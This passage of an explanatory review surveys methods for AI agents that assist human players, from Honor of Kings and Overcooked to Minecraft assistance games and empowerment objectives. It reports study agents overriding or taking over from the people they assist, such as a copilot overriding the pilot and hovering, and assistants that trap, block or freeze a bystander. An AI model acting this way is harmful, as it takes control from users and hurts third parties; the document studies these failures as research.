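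Old rounds are also a problem when the partner changes strategy. When Wang and colleagues swapped one simulated partner for another, CooT took one to six rounds to reach its normal score with the new partner. Six rounds is about four minutes at the pace of the human study. That delay may be acceptable over an evening of short games, but a player who switches from attacking to defending halfway through a match needs the agent to respond within that match.

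CooT's comparisons also give a reason to doubt the embedding in *Honor of Kings*. When Wang and colleagues added a partner embedding to HSP, its average score across five kitchens fell from 56 to 40. Adding PACE's identification method as well lowered it to 36. CooT, which reads the recordings directly, averaged 69. Wang and colleagues think the embedding lost details that mattered for coordination and produced misleading descriptions of unfamiliar partners. RLHG trains its embedding differently, to predict the human's results and choose actions, so it might not have the same weakness, but these results make the missing test more important.

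### Partners who adapt back

The simulated partners in these methods have fixed habits. When a person and an agent both adapt, they can change plan at the same moment, like two people trying to pass each other in a corridor. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent for this situation in a version of Overcooked with three recipes. Each recipe needs one ingredient from the human's side of the kitchen and one from the agent's, so the two must agree on a recipe without talking.

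The researchers first write three simple specialists, each of which always makes the same recipe. They then train followers with all three specialists, and the followers learn to wait and see which recipe their partner has chosen. In 85.5% of games, a follower commits to a recipe only after the specialist has. Finally, the researchers freeze the followers and train the NestRL agent with them. A network with memory summarises up to five games with the same partner in an embedding, which the policy takes as input. The network learns this embedding only from the game's reward, without a label for the partner.

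Freezing the followers prevents the two sides from developing a private code. When Biswas and colleagues trained pairs of agents together in the usual way, each pair succeeded every time, but success fell to 19% when they mixed the pairs up. Even agents that had settled on the same recipe often failed together.

The biggest benefit came from the choice of training partners. Biswas and colleagues trained several types of agent with the specialists and again with the followers, then tested them all with followers they had never met:

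| Type of agent | Trained with specialists | Trained with followers |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only (Generalist) | 53% | 87% |
| Memory, plus predicting the partner's actions (LIAMX) | 35% | 92% |
| Embedding, plus identifying the partner (PACE) | 56% | 83% |
| Embedding only (NestRL) | 63% | 82% |

Every type improved greatly, and two agents without a separate partner embedding did better than NestRL. An ordinary recurrent policy can remember what its partner has done and act on it, so it may not need a dedicated embedding if the training partners make remembering useful. But the test followers came from the same training process as the practice followers, so this result alone doesn't show how well the agents would adapt to people.

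The agents trained with followers had mostly learned to lead. NestRL committed to a recipe before its partner in about 80% of games, and when it did, the follower's first ingredient usually matched. Agents trained only with specialists tended to wait, and since followers also wait, the pair often got stuck.

Leading is harder when the partner can't make every recipe. In a larger kitchen with six recipes, each follower could make only two, and the agent didn't know which. NestRL succeeded in 77% of games, compared with 28% to 41% for agents trained with specialists. It learned to pick up an ingredient and hold it while watching the partner. Followers responded after a median of 12 steps if they could use the ingredient and 29 if they couldn't. After a wrong guess, the agent switched only 61% of the time to something the partner could make, and even when it did, the pair succeeded in only 21%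 of games. The overall success rate was high because the first ingredient was suitable in 87% of games.

Biswas and colleagues also gave the agent's role to GPT-6.1, a general-purpose language model with no training in the game. It succeeded in 89% of games when the partner could make everything, compared with NestRL's 82%, but in only 33% when the partner's abilities were hidden. In those games, its success rate rose from 16% in the first game with a partner to 46% in the fifth. It could work out what the partner was able to make, but too slowly for a series of five games.

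In the human study, 25 people played two rounds of five games with NestRL and two with PACE. They delivered the dish in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). Success rose over the course of a round with NestRL and stayed flat with PACE. On a seven-point scale, people rated NestRL more adaptive (4.42 against 2.56), and they felt less rushed with it. PACE appears to have trained with fixed partners, as usual, and in simulation it matched NestRL once it had trained with followers. The study is therefore better evidence for training with partners who adapt than for NestRL's embedding.

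### Telling the agent directly

People can also tell agents what they want. Before RLHG, Gao and several of the same colleagues built *Honor of Kings* agents that respond to messages, described in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (2023). The system translates each message into a *meta-command*, which specifies where to go, what to do there and for how long. Agents can propose meta-commands too. A selector network estimates the value of each proposal, and the agent's policy receives the chosen one as an extra input.

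If a player asks for help with a monster, the agent doesn't need to infer their goal by watching them walk towards it. A new message can also change the agent's plan immediately, without waiting for enough evidence against the old one, so messages are especially useful for people who change strategy mid-match.

Messages also have drawbacks. The player has to stop and send one, often during the fight in which they need help, and can ask only for things that the commands can express. For example, they can tell the agent to go to the river and attack, but not to leave them the final blow. The agent also doesn't have to obey, since the selector may choose another command. This protects the team from bad requests, but if the selector values commands by how much they help the team win, it will reject some that matter only to the player. The agent could combine observation and messages by relying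 on its estimate of the player most of the time and giving a recent request priority.

### Adapting to a person and helping them

An agent can adapt well to a person without helping them. Suppose that in Overcooked an agent can deliver ten soups a game if it does everything itself, and nine if it shares the work with a slow human. If its reward is the team's score, its best response is to take over, and a better estimate of the human's ability would only make it do so sooner. If its reward is the human's return, the same estimate would lead it to leave the human the jobs they can manage.

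TALENTS, CooT and NestRL all optimise the team's score, so their objective remains self-centred. NestRL shows how easily adapting to a player can differ from helping them. In simulation its agent usually chose the recipe, and people rated it as adaptive. This did no harm because every recipe was worth the same and participants had no reason to prefer one, but a player who wanted to make the potato salad might have found the agent bossy.

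RLHG has the opposite weakness. It rewards help, but its agent trained with only one human model. With varied partners, a single average baseline could make it unclear who was being helped. Suppose a strong player would get 6 points from a given position with the original agent, and a weak player would get 2. If both get 5 with the trained agent, measuring against the average baseline of 4 gives each a gain of 1. Measured against separate baselines, the strong player loses 1 point and the weak player gains 3.

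Even then, the agent would be conditioning on what people do, which is an unreliable guide to what they want. A cook who never serves soup may enjoy chopping, or may not have found the serving counter. If the agent takes over serving, it pleases the cook who enjoys chopping but leaves the lost cook with no reason to look for the counter.

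## Helping when the human's goal is unknown

An agent that doesn't know what a player wants can try to work it out from what the player does. It can also give the player more control over the game, which should be useful whatever they want. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by surveying players about their goals beforehand, but an agent can't learn from a survey what a particular player wants in a given match.

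### Inferring the goal

An *assistance game* is a two-player game in which a human and an assistant share a reward that only the human knows at the start. Fern and colleagues studied such games in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave them a general form in 2016. The reward depends on parameters θ, which describe the goal. The game picks θ at random and shows it to the human alone. Both players then act at every step, and together they try to maximise

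$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

The human's policy, π_H, can use the goal, θ. The assistant has to learn the goal by watching, because its policy, π_R, can use only the history of states and actions.

Suppose the human wants a wall of ten blocks, and the assistant thinks it is 60% likely to be stone and 40% likely to be wood. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. If the assistant immediately builds the whole wall in stone, the expected reward is 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2. If it waits for the human to place the first block, it can see the material, and the pair earn all 10. But waiting may leave the assistant nothing to build by the time it is certain of the goal. *MindZero* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a task where a helper watches someone assemble coloured blocks. A late guess leaves little time to help,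 and an early wrong guess can take a lot of work to undo.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play many rounds together. Its algorithms guarantee that the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint plan would earn. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. Progress toward the 63% can be slow, because the bound on the average shortfall from that level halves only after about 16 times as many rounds. These are worst-case results, and a game whose goals follow a pattern can be much easier.

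### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Earlier experiments with assistance games used small grids and fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger assistance game in Minecraft. The human follows a house blueprint that the assistant can't see. They work in an 11 × 10 × 10 block space for up to 1,500 steps. At each step, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. A correct change to the house earns 1 point and a mistake loses 1, whoever makes it.

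There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but the blueprints come from houses that people designed, and houses have floors, walls and roofs. A few blocks therefore reveal a lot about the rest. The assistant can do some jobs while knowing hardly anything about the goal, such as digging out the foundation once the human has outlined it, but decorations are much harder to guess.

Laidlaw and colleagues first used PPO to train an assistant alongside a model that imitated recorded human players. The assistant easily built a house when it could see the blueprint, but gave almost no help when it couldn't.

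The likely reason is that the assistant places most blocks incorrectly early in training. If 10% of them are right, each block has an expected reward of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, while placing none carries no penalty. The assistant therefore most easily learns to place no blocks, and without practice it never gets better at placing them. The reward is also noisy, because it includes everything the human model earns, which was a problem for HRE in *Honor of Kings* too, and because even a sensible guess about the house sometimes loses a point.

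Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it places removes some noise, which helped slightly. But as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, it also gives the assistant a reason to stop the human from placing blocks so that it can place them itself. The assistant would then have the same incentive as the agent that takes the coin.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that PPO failed because it had to learn both the goal and how to act on it from one noisy signal. But better prediction alone doesn't seem to be enough. When they also trained the best PPO assistant to predict the house, its share of the building fell from 7.2% to 2.8%.

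### How AssistanceZero plans

AssistanceZero learns to predict the goal and then uses a separate search to decide what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search ahead because it knows the rules and can recognise a win. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a goal the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero's network therefore has to predict both. It takes in the history of the game, *h*, and has four outputs:

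- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- the expected return from this point on
- the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house
- a probability for each action the human could take next

With ten types of block (counting air as one) and 1,100 locations, the third output needs only 11,000 numbers, so the network doesn't have to process 10⁴⁰⁰ houses one by one.

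Before each move, the program simulates many ways the game might continue. At each simulated step, it chooses the assistant's action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}$$

*Q* is the action's average result in the simulations so far, *N* is the number of times the search has tried the action, π is the probability from the network's first output, and *c* sets how much to explore. The first term favours actions that have worked well, and the second favours promising actions that the search has rarely tried.

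The program then draws a human action from the network's predictions, adds both actions to the history to get *h′*, and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals:

$$\hat{R}(h,a^H,a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

Suppose the network gives an empty location a 70% chance of being stone in the finished house, a 20% chance of staying empty and a 10% chance of being glass. Placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 points, and placing glass is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Because the network also updates its predictions after each simulated human action, the search can favour waiting when the human's next block is likely to show what belongs there, as in the wall example.

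During training, the program has access to the real blueprint and the human model's actions, so it can correct those two predictions directly. It also trains the first output to imitate the search's choices, so the assistant doesn't depend only on a noisy score to learn what the human wants.

The first test used 1,000 games with houses that the assistant had not seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Human model's actions | Built by the assistant |
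|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off its search at test time, so its advantage over PPO came from what it had learned, not from extra computation during the game. A version without memory, however, contributed nothing.

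The human model in this test was slower than a person. After 10 minutes of building alone, the best imitation model had completed 41% of a house, compared with 80% for people. Laidlaw and colleagues then added tree search to the imitation model, which raised its completion to 75% while keeping its choices fairly human. They used this model to train the assistant for their remaining tests. The stronger partner completed 90.0% of the house without help, so AssistanceZero mainly reduced the partner's work. It cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179 but raised completion only to 92.6%, an increase about the size of the margin of error.

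### Building with real people

Sixteen people took part in the human study. Each had a different house and built it five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with an imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced Minecraft player who couldn't see the blueprint. The order of the conditions varied to balance out learning, and the researchers didn't tell participants how the assistants differed.

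| Assistant | Helpfulness, out of 5 (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Imitation-trained | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when working alone (one-sided p < 0.05). They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a person broke one or two of several blocks the assistant had wrongly placed, the assistant removed the rest.

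The imitation-trained assistant was not a strong baseline, because its only examples of how to assist came from nine games with one expert. Before that, it had learned to predict a builder's actions from 10,000 simulated games. The study is therefore better evidence that AssistanceZero is useful than that imitation can't work.

It also counts doing less work as being helped, which makes sense for someone who wants a finished house but not for someone who enjoys laying the bricks. As in Overcooked, a shared score encourages the assistant to take over. An assistance game can avoid this if θ includes who does what. For example, some blocks could be worth more when the human places them. The assistant would then have to infer which jobs the person wants to keep, as well as what the house should look like.

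### Increasing the human's control

Goal inference depends on having a suitable set of possible goals and a good model of how people pursue them. *Empowerment* requires neither. It measures how strongly a person's actions determine which future states come about:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(A;S' \mid s), \qquad I(A;S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A,s)$$

*A* is the person's action, or a sequence of actions, and *S′* is the resulting state. *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The difference, *I*, is the *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the resulting state. Empowerment is the maximum value of *I* over all the ways the person might choose their actions.

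Suppose a player is in a room with two doors. They can try the left door, try the right door or stay put, and trying a locked door leaves them where they are. Each action has a certain result, so the second entropy is zero. The first is highest when every place the player could end up is equally likely, which makes empowerment the base-2 logarithm of the number of places:

| Open doors | Where the player can end up | Empowerment |
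|---|---|---|
| None | This room | 0 bits |
| Right only | This room or the right-hand room | 1 bit |
| Both, leading to different rooms | This room or either of the others | 1.58 bits |
| Both, leading to the same room | This room or the other | 1 bit |

An agent rewarded for the player's empowerment would open the second door if it led somewhere new, even without knowing which room the player wanted. Reliability also affects empowerment. If the left door led to a new room but jammed half the time, opening it would raise empowerment only to 1.17 bits.

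Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned this idea into a method called Assistance via Empowerment. It adds the human's empowerment to whatever other reward the agent has:

$$R(s_a,s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h) + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here *s_a* and *s_h* are the states of the agent and the human, and *c* sets the weight of empowerment. In one test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated human in the middle of a grid, and only the agent could move them. Du and colleagues compared empowerment with an agent that inferred the human's goal from their movements:

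| Agent | Human reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, choosing between two goals, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inference, choosing between two wrong goals | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inference, with every square a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The agent inferred the human's goal faster when its list of possible goals was short and included the right one. When the agent was wrong or unsure, it sometimes put a block on the actual goal. The human then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the agent no new information, so neither moved again. An empowering agent would move the block because the block reduces the number of places the human can go.

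Du and colleagues also had 20 people use thrusters to land a simulated spacecraft. A copilot could override their commands but couldn't see the landing site. Calculating empowerment took too long for live play, so the researchers replaced it with a rougher measure, the spread of the craft's final positions in ten random simulations. People landed successfully in 33% of games when the copilot's reward included this measure and in 17% when it didn't.

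The copilot had learned to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. But when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. A landed craft can't go anywhere else, so an agent that only keeps options open has no reason to land. Participants said the empowering copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated their own control higher, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

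### Learning which actions matter

Simulating random futures becomes less useful as a game gets more complicated, since most random futures are nothing like what a person would do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead learn from the states that follow the human's actual actions. They maximise *effective empowerment*:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t I(a^H_t;s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

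Here *s⁺* is a state some random number of steps ahead. The formula uses the human's own behaviour instead of a maximum over ways of choosing, which makes effective empowerment easier to estimate but changes what it measures. If the player in the room with two open doors always takes the same one, their effective empowerment is zero because their action is completely predictable. Opening a door they never use doesn't increase it either.

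The method is called Empowerment via Successor Representations. A successor representation is a learned summary of the states likely to follow from the present one. The method learns two scores for each possible future state, one that takes the human's action into account and one that doesn't. It trains them by contrast: given a moment in a game and a batch of later states, the networks have to pick out the state that really followed. The difference between the two scores then estimates

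$$\log\frac{P(s^+ \mid s,a^R,a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s,a^R)}$$

and this is the assistant's reward. Suppose a served soup follows 40% of the time when the human adds an onion, but only 10% of the time overall. If the human adds an onion and the soup follows, the reward is log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2 bits. If the soup was going to arrive whatever the human did, the reward is zero. The assistant therefore gains nothing from making a soup in which the human plays no part.

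Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and how well people achieve their goals:

$$\mathcal{E}^{1/2} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

𝒥 is the human's average return over all the goals they might have, and β measures how consistently they choose better actions over worse ones. The proof relies on four assumptions:

- The human is more likely to choose an action the better it is for their goal, according to a standard formula.
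- Their possible goals are spread evenly over the states of the game, so no state is more likely to matter than another.
- Every state is reachable.
- The agent looks far enough ahead, with a discount factor close to 1.

The result guarantees a minimum average return, but it doesn't guarantee that the return will rise. When β = *e*, the factor is 1, so an assistant that raises effective empowerment from 1 to 4 raises the guaranteed minimum from 1 to 2. But if the human was already getting 3, their return could drop to 2 without contradicting the theorem. The second assumption also describes most games poorly, since few players want to reach states such as being alone and nearly dead in the enemy's jungle in *Honor of Kings*.

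In Overcooked, Myers and colleagues tested the method with a simulated partner that imitated human play:

| Kitchen | Successor representations | Inferring the reward | Assistance via Empowerment | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in all three kitchens, but the methods it was compared with were weak. An assistant that pressed buttons at random did about as well as reward inference in two kitchens and much better in the third. The table shows that an agent can learn to help without being told the goal, but not that empowerment beats a good method of inference. No people took part, and the agent must be able to observe the human's actions, which may be difficult outside a game.

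In one Coordination Ring episode, one pot was nearly full and another was empty. An agent trained with this objective waited for the human to put an onion in the empty pot, then added one itself. An agent trained only to serve soup quickly might have finished the fuller pot first. Following the human's lead gives the human's choices more influence, but it could also delay the soup.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to coding assistants by training language models to complete only the predictable parts of a program. In a study of 18 people, 78% preferred the trained assistant to an untrained one whose suggestions were limited in length.

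### When to infer and when to empower

AssistanceZero coped with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This shows that the number of goals alone doesn't determine whether inference works, although Du and colleagues' grid had made a large number look like a serious problem. The blueprints AssistanceZero trained on had taught it what houses look like, so each block the human placed ruled out a huge number of possibilities. It would probably give much less help to someone building something unlike a house, such as a giant chicken, because it might keep trying to add parts of a house.

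Empowerment should be more useful in that case, since clearing space and removing obstacles would help with either a chicken or a house. It offers less help with finishing, because an assistant that doesn't track the human's specific goal has no reason to build the particular roof the human needs. It may even get in the way when people choose to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family who decide to have a child, which leaves them with fewer choices of holiday. In *Honor of Kings*, a player might want to risk everything on a final attack, while an agent trained on empowerment alone could try to prolong the match.

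No experiment has compared AssistanceZero with successor representations, so the choice depends mainly on what the developer knows. An agent that infers the human's goal can give more specific help if recordings show what people usually want and how they go about it. If the recordings are poor or the goals are unusual, an agent trained to empower the human is less likely to push them towards something they never wanted.

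Suppose two cooks never serve soup, one because they enjoy chopping and the other because they can't find the counter. Their goals are hard to infer because they behave the same way. An assistant that assumes people know the kitchen will conclude that both prefer chopping. Clearing a path to the counter would let the first cook keep chopping and make it easier for the second to find the counter. But under effective empowerment, the path has no value until somebody starts to use it.

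Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, suggest a middle course. They measure a person's power by how reliably they can achieve each of many possible goals:

$$I_h = \log_2\sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

*C* is the person's chance of achieving goal *g*, reduced if it takes a long time. Setting ζ above 1 favours goals they can achieve reliably. Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits, as in the example of the doors. Heitzig and Potham propose weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it and updating those weights as the agent watches. An agent that updated slowly would mostly keep the person's options open, while one that updated quickly would behave more like the assistant in an assistance game.

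Heitzig and Potham's measure also allows for human error. Ordinary empowerment always rises with another distinct, reliable option, but people make more mistakes when they have more options. Heitzig and Potham model a person who becomes less likely to pick the option they want as the number of options grows. With ζ = 2 and a consistency β of 2, the best number of options is about six, and the person then gets the one they want about 60% of the time. Offering more would reduce the person's power by this measure. The paper has no experiments testing this prediction.

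### The person the agent isn't helping

So far, only one human has been in the game. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander, whom the agent has no instructions to help or harm. A later revision of the paper tested 400 small grids with walls and movable boxes, where a simulated user and bystander each walked towards their own goals. The assistant was trained either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to help the user reach their goal. Yang and colleagues call the second objective goal inference, although they write in the appendix that the assistant can see the user's goal.

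They say that an assistant *disempowers* the bystander if it leaves them with less effective empowerment than a reference assistant that acts at random. As with the human baseline, a different reference could give a different answer. The table shows how often this happened, with 100 layouts for each type of assistant:

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
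|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The often-quoted range of 27% to 96% therefore covers both objectives. Knowing the user's goal did not protect the bystander. The difference between the objectives was statistically significant for the two assistants that could move any box, and with both, the bystander did better when the assistant maximised empowerment.

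Most of these percentages are hard to interpret because the definition counts any decrease, however small. If Yang and colleagues applied it as written, an assistant that affected the bystander no more than the random one did would still show a decrease in about half the layouts, because the estimates are noisy. Rates between 43% and 61% therefore don't show that a bystander usually loses out, though noise alone wouldn't explain the 96%. The grids were also only five squares wide, and the program that generated them started each user next to boxes that could trap them, so people could get in each other's way more easily than on a large map.

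In the worst layouts, though, the assistants clearly harmed the bystander. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the game. Another narrowed a passage and stayed in the gap. A third found the bystander trapped in a corner and left them there, because the user never needed that corner. The assistant that could freeze people did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

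Yang and colleagues think the goal-pursuing assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements made it harder to predict how the user would reach the goal. The empowerment calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it already allowed for some interference, and freezing the bystander brought less benefit. If this explanation is right, the bystander was safer because of a detail of how the researchers estimated empowerment, and a different estimate might remove that protection.

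### Teams with several humans

Gao and colleagues' teams had only one human each, so helping that player could not make the match worse for a human teammate. With two humans, an agent trained to raise one player's return might escort that player to a monster the other had been about to fight. The first player's human gain would be positive and the team might still win, so neither measure would show that the second player had a worse match.

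Teammates differ somewhat from Yang and colleagues' bystanders because they share at least the goal of winning. The task reward would discourage an agent from locking a teammate in a corner, because that would lose matches. But it wouldn't protect players' personal goals. For example, two players can't both take the same monster, and the team gains about as much whichever of them takes it. A developer would therefore need to measure each human's return separately and train with more than one human model on the team.

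The most direct remedy is to reward the agent for everyone's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this by rewarding an assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, weighted equally. They used 110 new layouts in which players had to collect a key before reaching a goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them (96%), so that objective can disempower the bystander more often than the earlier table shows. In those 106 layouts, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached their goals significantly more often, but the user did so significantly less often.

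Some loss for the user is hard to avoid when two people need the same space, but an agent that maximises the sum of both players' options, measured in bits, can put the whole loss on one person. Suppose the agent can either give one player eight options and leave the other with one, or give each of them two. Taking the base-2 logarithm of each player's options, the first totals 3 + 0 = 3 bits and the second 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent picks the first and leaves one player with no choice.

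Heitzig and Potham designed their objective to prevent this. It combines the power of all the humans as

$$P = -\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where a larger ξ gives more protection to whoever has the least power. With ξ = 1, the unequal choice scores −log₂(2⁻³ + 2⁰) = −0.17 and the equal one scores −log₂(2⁻¹ + 2⁻¹) = 0, so the agent gives each player two options. More people require a higher ξ. In a team of five humans who each have 1 bit, ξ must be at least log₂ 5, or about 2.32, to ensure that no gain for the other four can justify taking away one player's last choice.

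## The Honor of Kings trial with human players

The 30 players who had voted on their goals, 15 from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%, also took part in the trial. The game's provider recruited them, and all had more than three years' experience. No novices took part, although Gao and colleagues suggest that agents like theirs could keep novices interested in the game.

### How the trial worked

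Each participant played 20 matches of 10 to 20 minutes. Their four teammates in each match were either all Wukong agents or all RLHG agents, chosen at random, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. The opposing team always had four Wukong agents and the human model, JueWu-SL. When a participant played with Wukong, the two teams therefore differed only in their fifth player. The top 1% group won 52% of those matches, which fits the researchers' view that JueWu-SL plays at about the level of the top 1%.

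Wukong performs about as many actions a minute as a top professional, but it normally reacts within 193 milliseconds. The researchers slowed the agents' reactions to 320 milliseconds to match strong human players.

Participants earned $5 a match, plus $2 for each win. They read in the consent form that they should win as often as they could and that their teammates would help them achieve their individual goals, which the instruction screens explained. After each match they rated their teammates from 1 to 5 on four questions.

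### What the players achieved

Both groups did better on all four personal goals with RLHG, and both won fewer matches:

| | Top 30%, Wukong | Top 30%, RLHG | Top 1%, Wukong | Top 1%, RLHG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVP score | 7.44 | 9.10 | 8.86 | 10.28 |
| Highlights | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Participation | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Resources | 4.98 | 5.80 | 5.30 | 6.28 |
| Matches won | 34% | 30% | 52% | 46.7% |

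Gao and colleagues call the gains on personal goals significant but report no statistical tests. They give a standard deviation for each average without saying whether it measures variation between matches or between players. The one for highlights probably describes how much the 15 players' averages differed, because it is too small to measure variation between matches. Highlights come in whole numbers, so an average of 0.53 per match requires a standard deviation between matches of at least 0.50, and the reported figure is 0.21.

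If the other standard deviations also describe variation between players, the MVP gain is about seven times its standard error in the top 30% group and about five times in the top 1% group. The gains in highlights and participation are all more than three times their standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for any of these gains. The resource gains are less clear, because they are only about one standard error if the variation is between players but close to three if it is between matches. Comparing each player's results across the two agents would be more precise, but the paper doesn't do this.

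With RLHG, the top 30% group did better on every personal goal than the top 1% group did with Wukong. Gao and colleagues rightly present this as a sign of how much the agent helped. But personal statistics are a poor measure of a player's strength once the agents are trying to raise them. Despite its better statistics, the top 30% group won 30% of its matches, compared with 52% for the top 1% group.

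The trial measured the same goals that RLHG's training rewarded. According to *MVP-Shapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), *Honor of Kings* calculates its MVP score with a formula based on kills, deaths and assists, all of which appear in the human reward. A higher MVP score therefore shows that the agent did what it had learned to do, but isn't independent evidence that players had a better match.

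The trial shows that the training carried over to people, even though RLHG was trained with only one human model. The top 30% group gained at least as much as the top 1% group on every goal except resources. This suggests that training with a single strong partner was enough for the agent to help somewhat weaker players too.

### Did the teams really win less often?

Each group played 15 × 20 = 300 matches. If the random assignment split them evenly, each win rate comes from 150 matches:

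| | Wins with Wukong | Wins with RLHG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 51 of 150 | 45 of 150 | 6 matches |
| Top 1% | 78 of 150 | 70 of 150 | 8 matches |

An even split is a reasonable guess, since all four reported percentages then correspond to whole numbers of wins.

To see whether six matches could be chance, suppose that the two agents were equally good at winning. The best estimate of their shared win rate in the top 30% group is (51 + 45)/300 = 32%, and the standard error of the difference is

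$$\sqrt{0.32 \times 0.68 \times \left(\frac{1}{150}+\frac{1}{150}\right)} \approx 0.054$$

or 5.4 percentage points. The observed drop of 4 points is only 0.74 standard errors. Equally good agents would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 46% of the time. For the top 1% group, the drop of 5.3 points is 0.92 standard errors, and the corresponding figure is 36%. Combining the groups gives an average drop of 4.7 points and a figure of 24%.

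The drop in win rate could easily be due to chance, but the trial can't rule out that RLHG makes teams lose more often. The 95% confidence interval for the combined change runs from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 3. Losing 12 more matches in every hundred would seriously disappoint many players.

The simulated matches of Gao and colleagues make it more likely that the drop in win rate is real. RLHG won slightly less often in those matches too, and with 10,000 matches for each agent, the standard error of the difference is less than one percentage point. The size of the drop with human players is still unknown. Reliably detecting a drop of 4.7 points would take roughly 1,700 matches with each agent, and the trial had about 300.

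A trial of this size can detect a larger effect. *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* reports a similar trial of the agents that respond to messages. In it, 15 players from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30% each played 20 matches as the only human on their team. The weaker group won 37% of matches with these agents and 23% with agents that ignored messages, while the stronger group won 54% and 42%. Each percentage comes from about 100 matches, so chance would produce a gap this large, averaged across the two groups, less than 1% of the time.

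Participants in that trial also preferred the agents that responded to them, but those agents won more often, so the trial couldn't show whether people liked the responsiveness or the extra wins. In the RLHG trial, the preferred agents won no more often, and probably slightly less often, so extra wins are unlikely to explain the preference.

### What the players thought

The ratings favoured RLHG on every question. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals:

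| | Top 30%, Wukong | Top 30%, RLHG | Top 1%, Wukong | Top 1%, RLHG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable behaviour | 2.03 ± 0.31 | 3.60 ± 0.30 | 2.81 ± 0.21 | 4.06 ± 0.30 |
| Help with own goals | 2.10 ± 0.40 | 3.50 ± 0.24 | 2.94 ± 0.21 | 4.14 ± 0.25 |
| Gaming experience | 2.40 ± 0.41 | 4.01 ± 0.30 | 3.06 ± 0.27 | 4.22 ± 0.30 |
| Overall preference | 2.65 ± 0.35 | 3.95 ± 0.28 | 3.06 ± 0.21 | 4.19 ± 0.29 |

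These are large differences for a five-point scale. Gaming experience rose by 1.61 points in the top 30% group and 1.16 in the top 1% group, and overall preference rose by 1.30 and 1.13. The intervals for the two agents do not overlap in any row.

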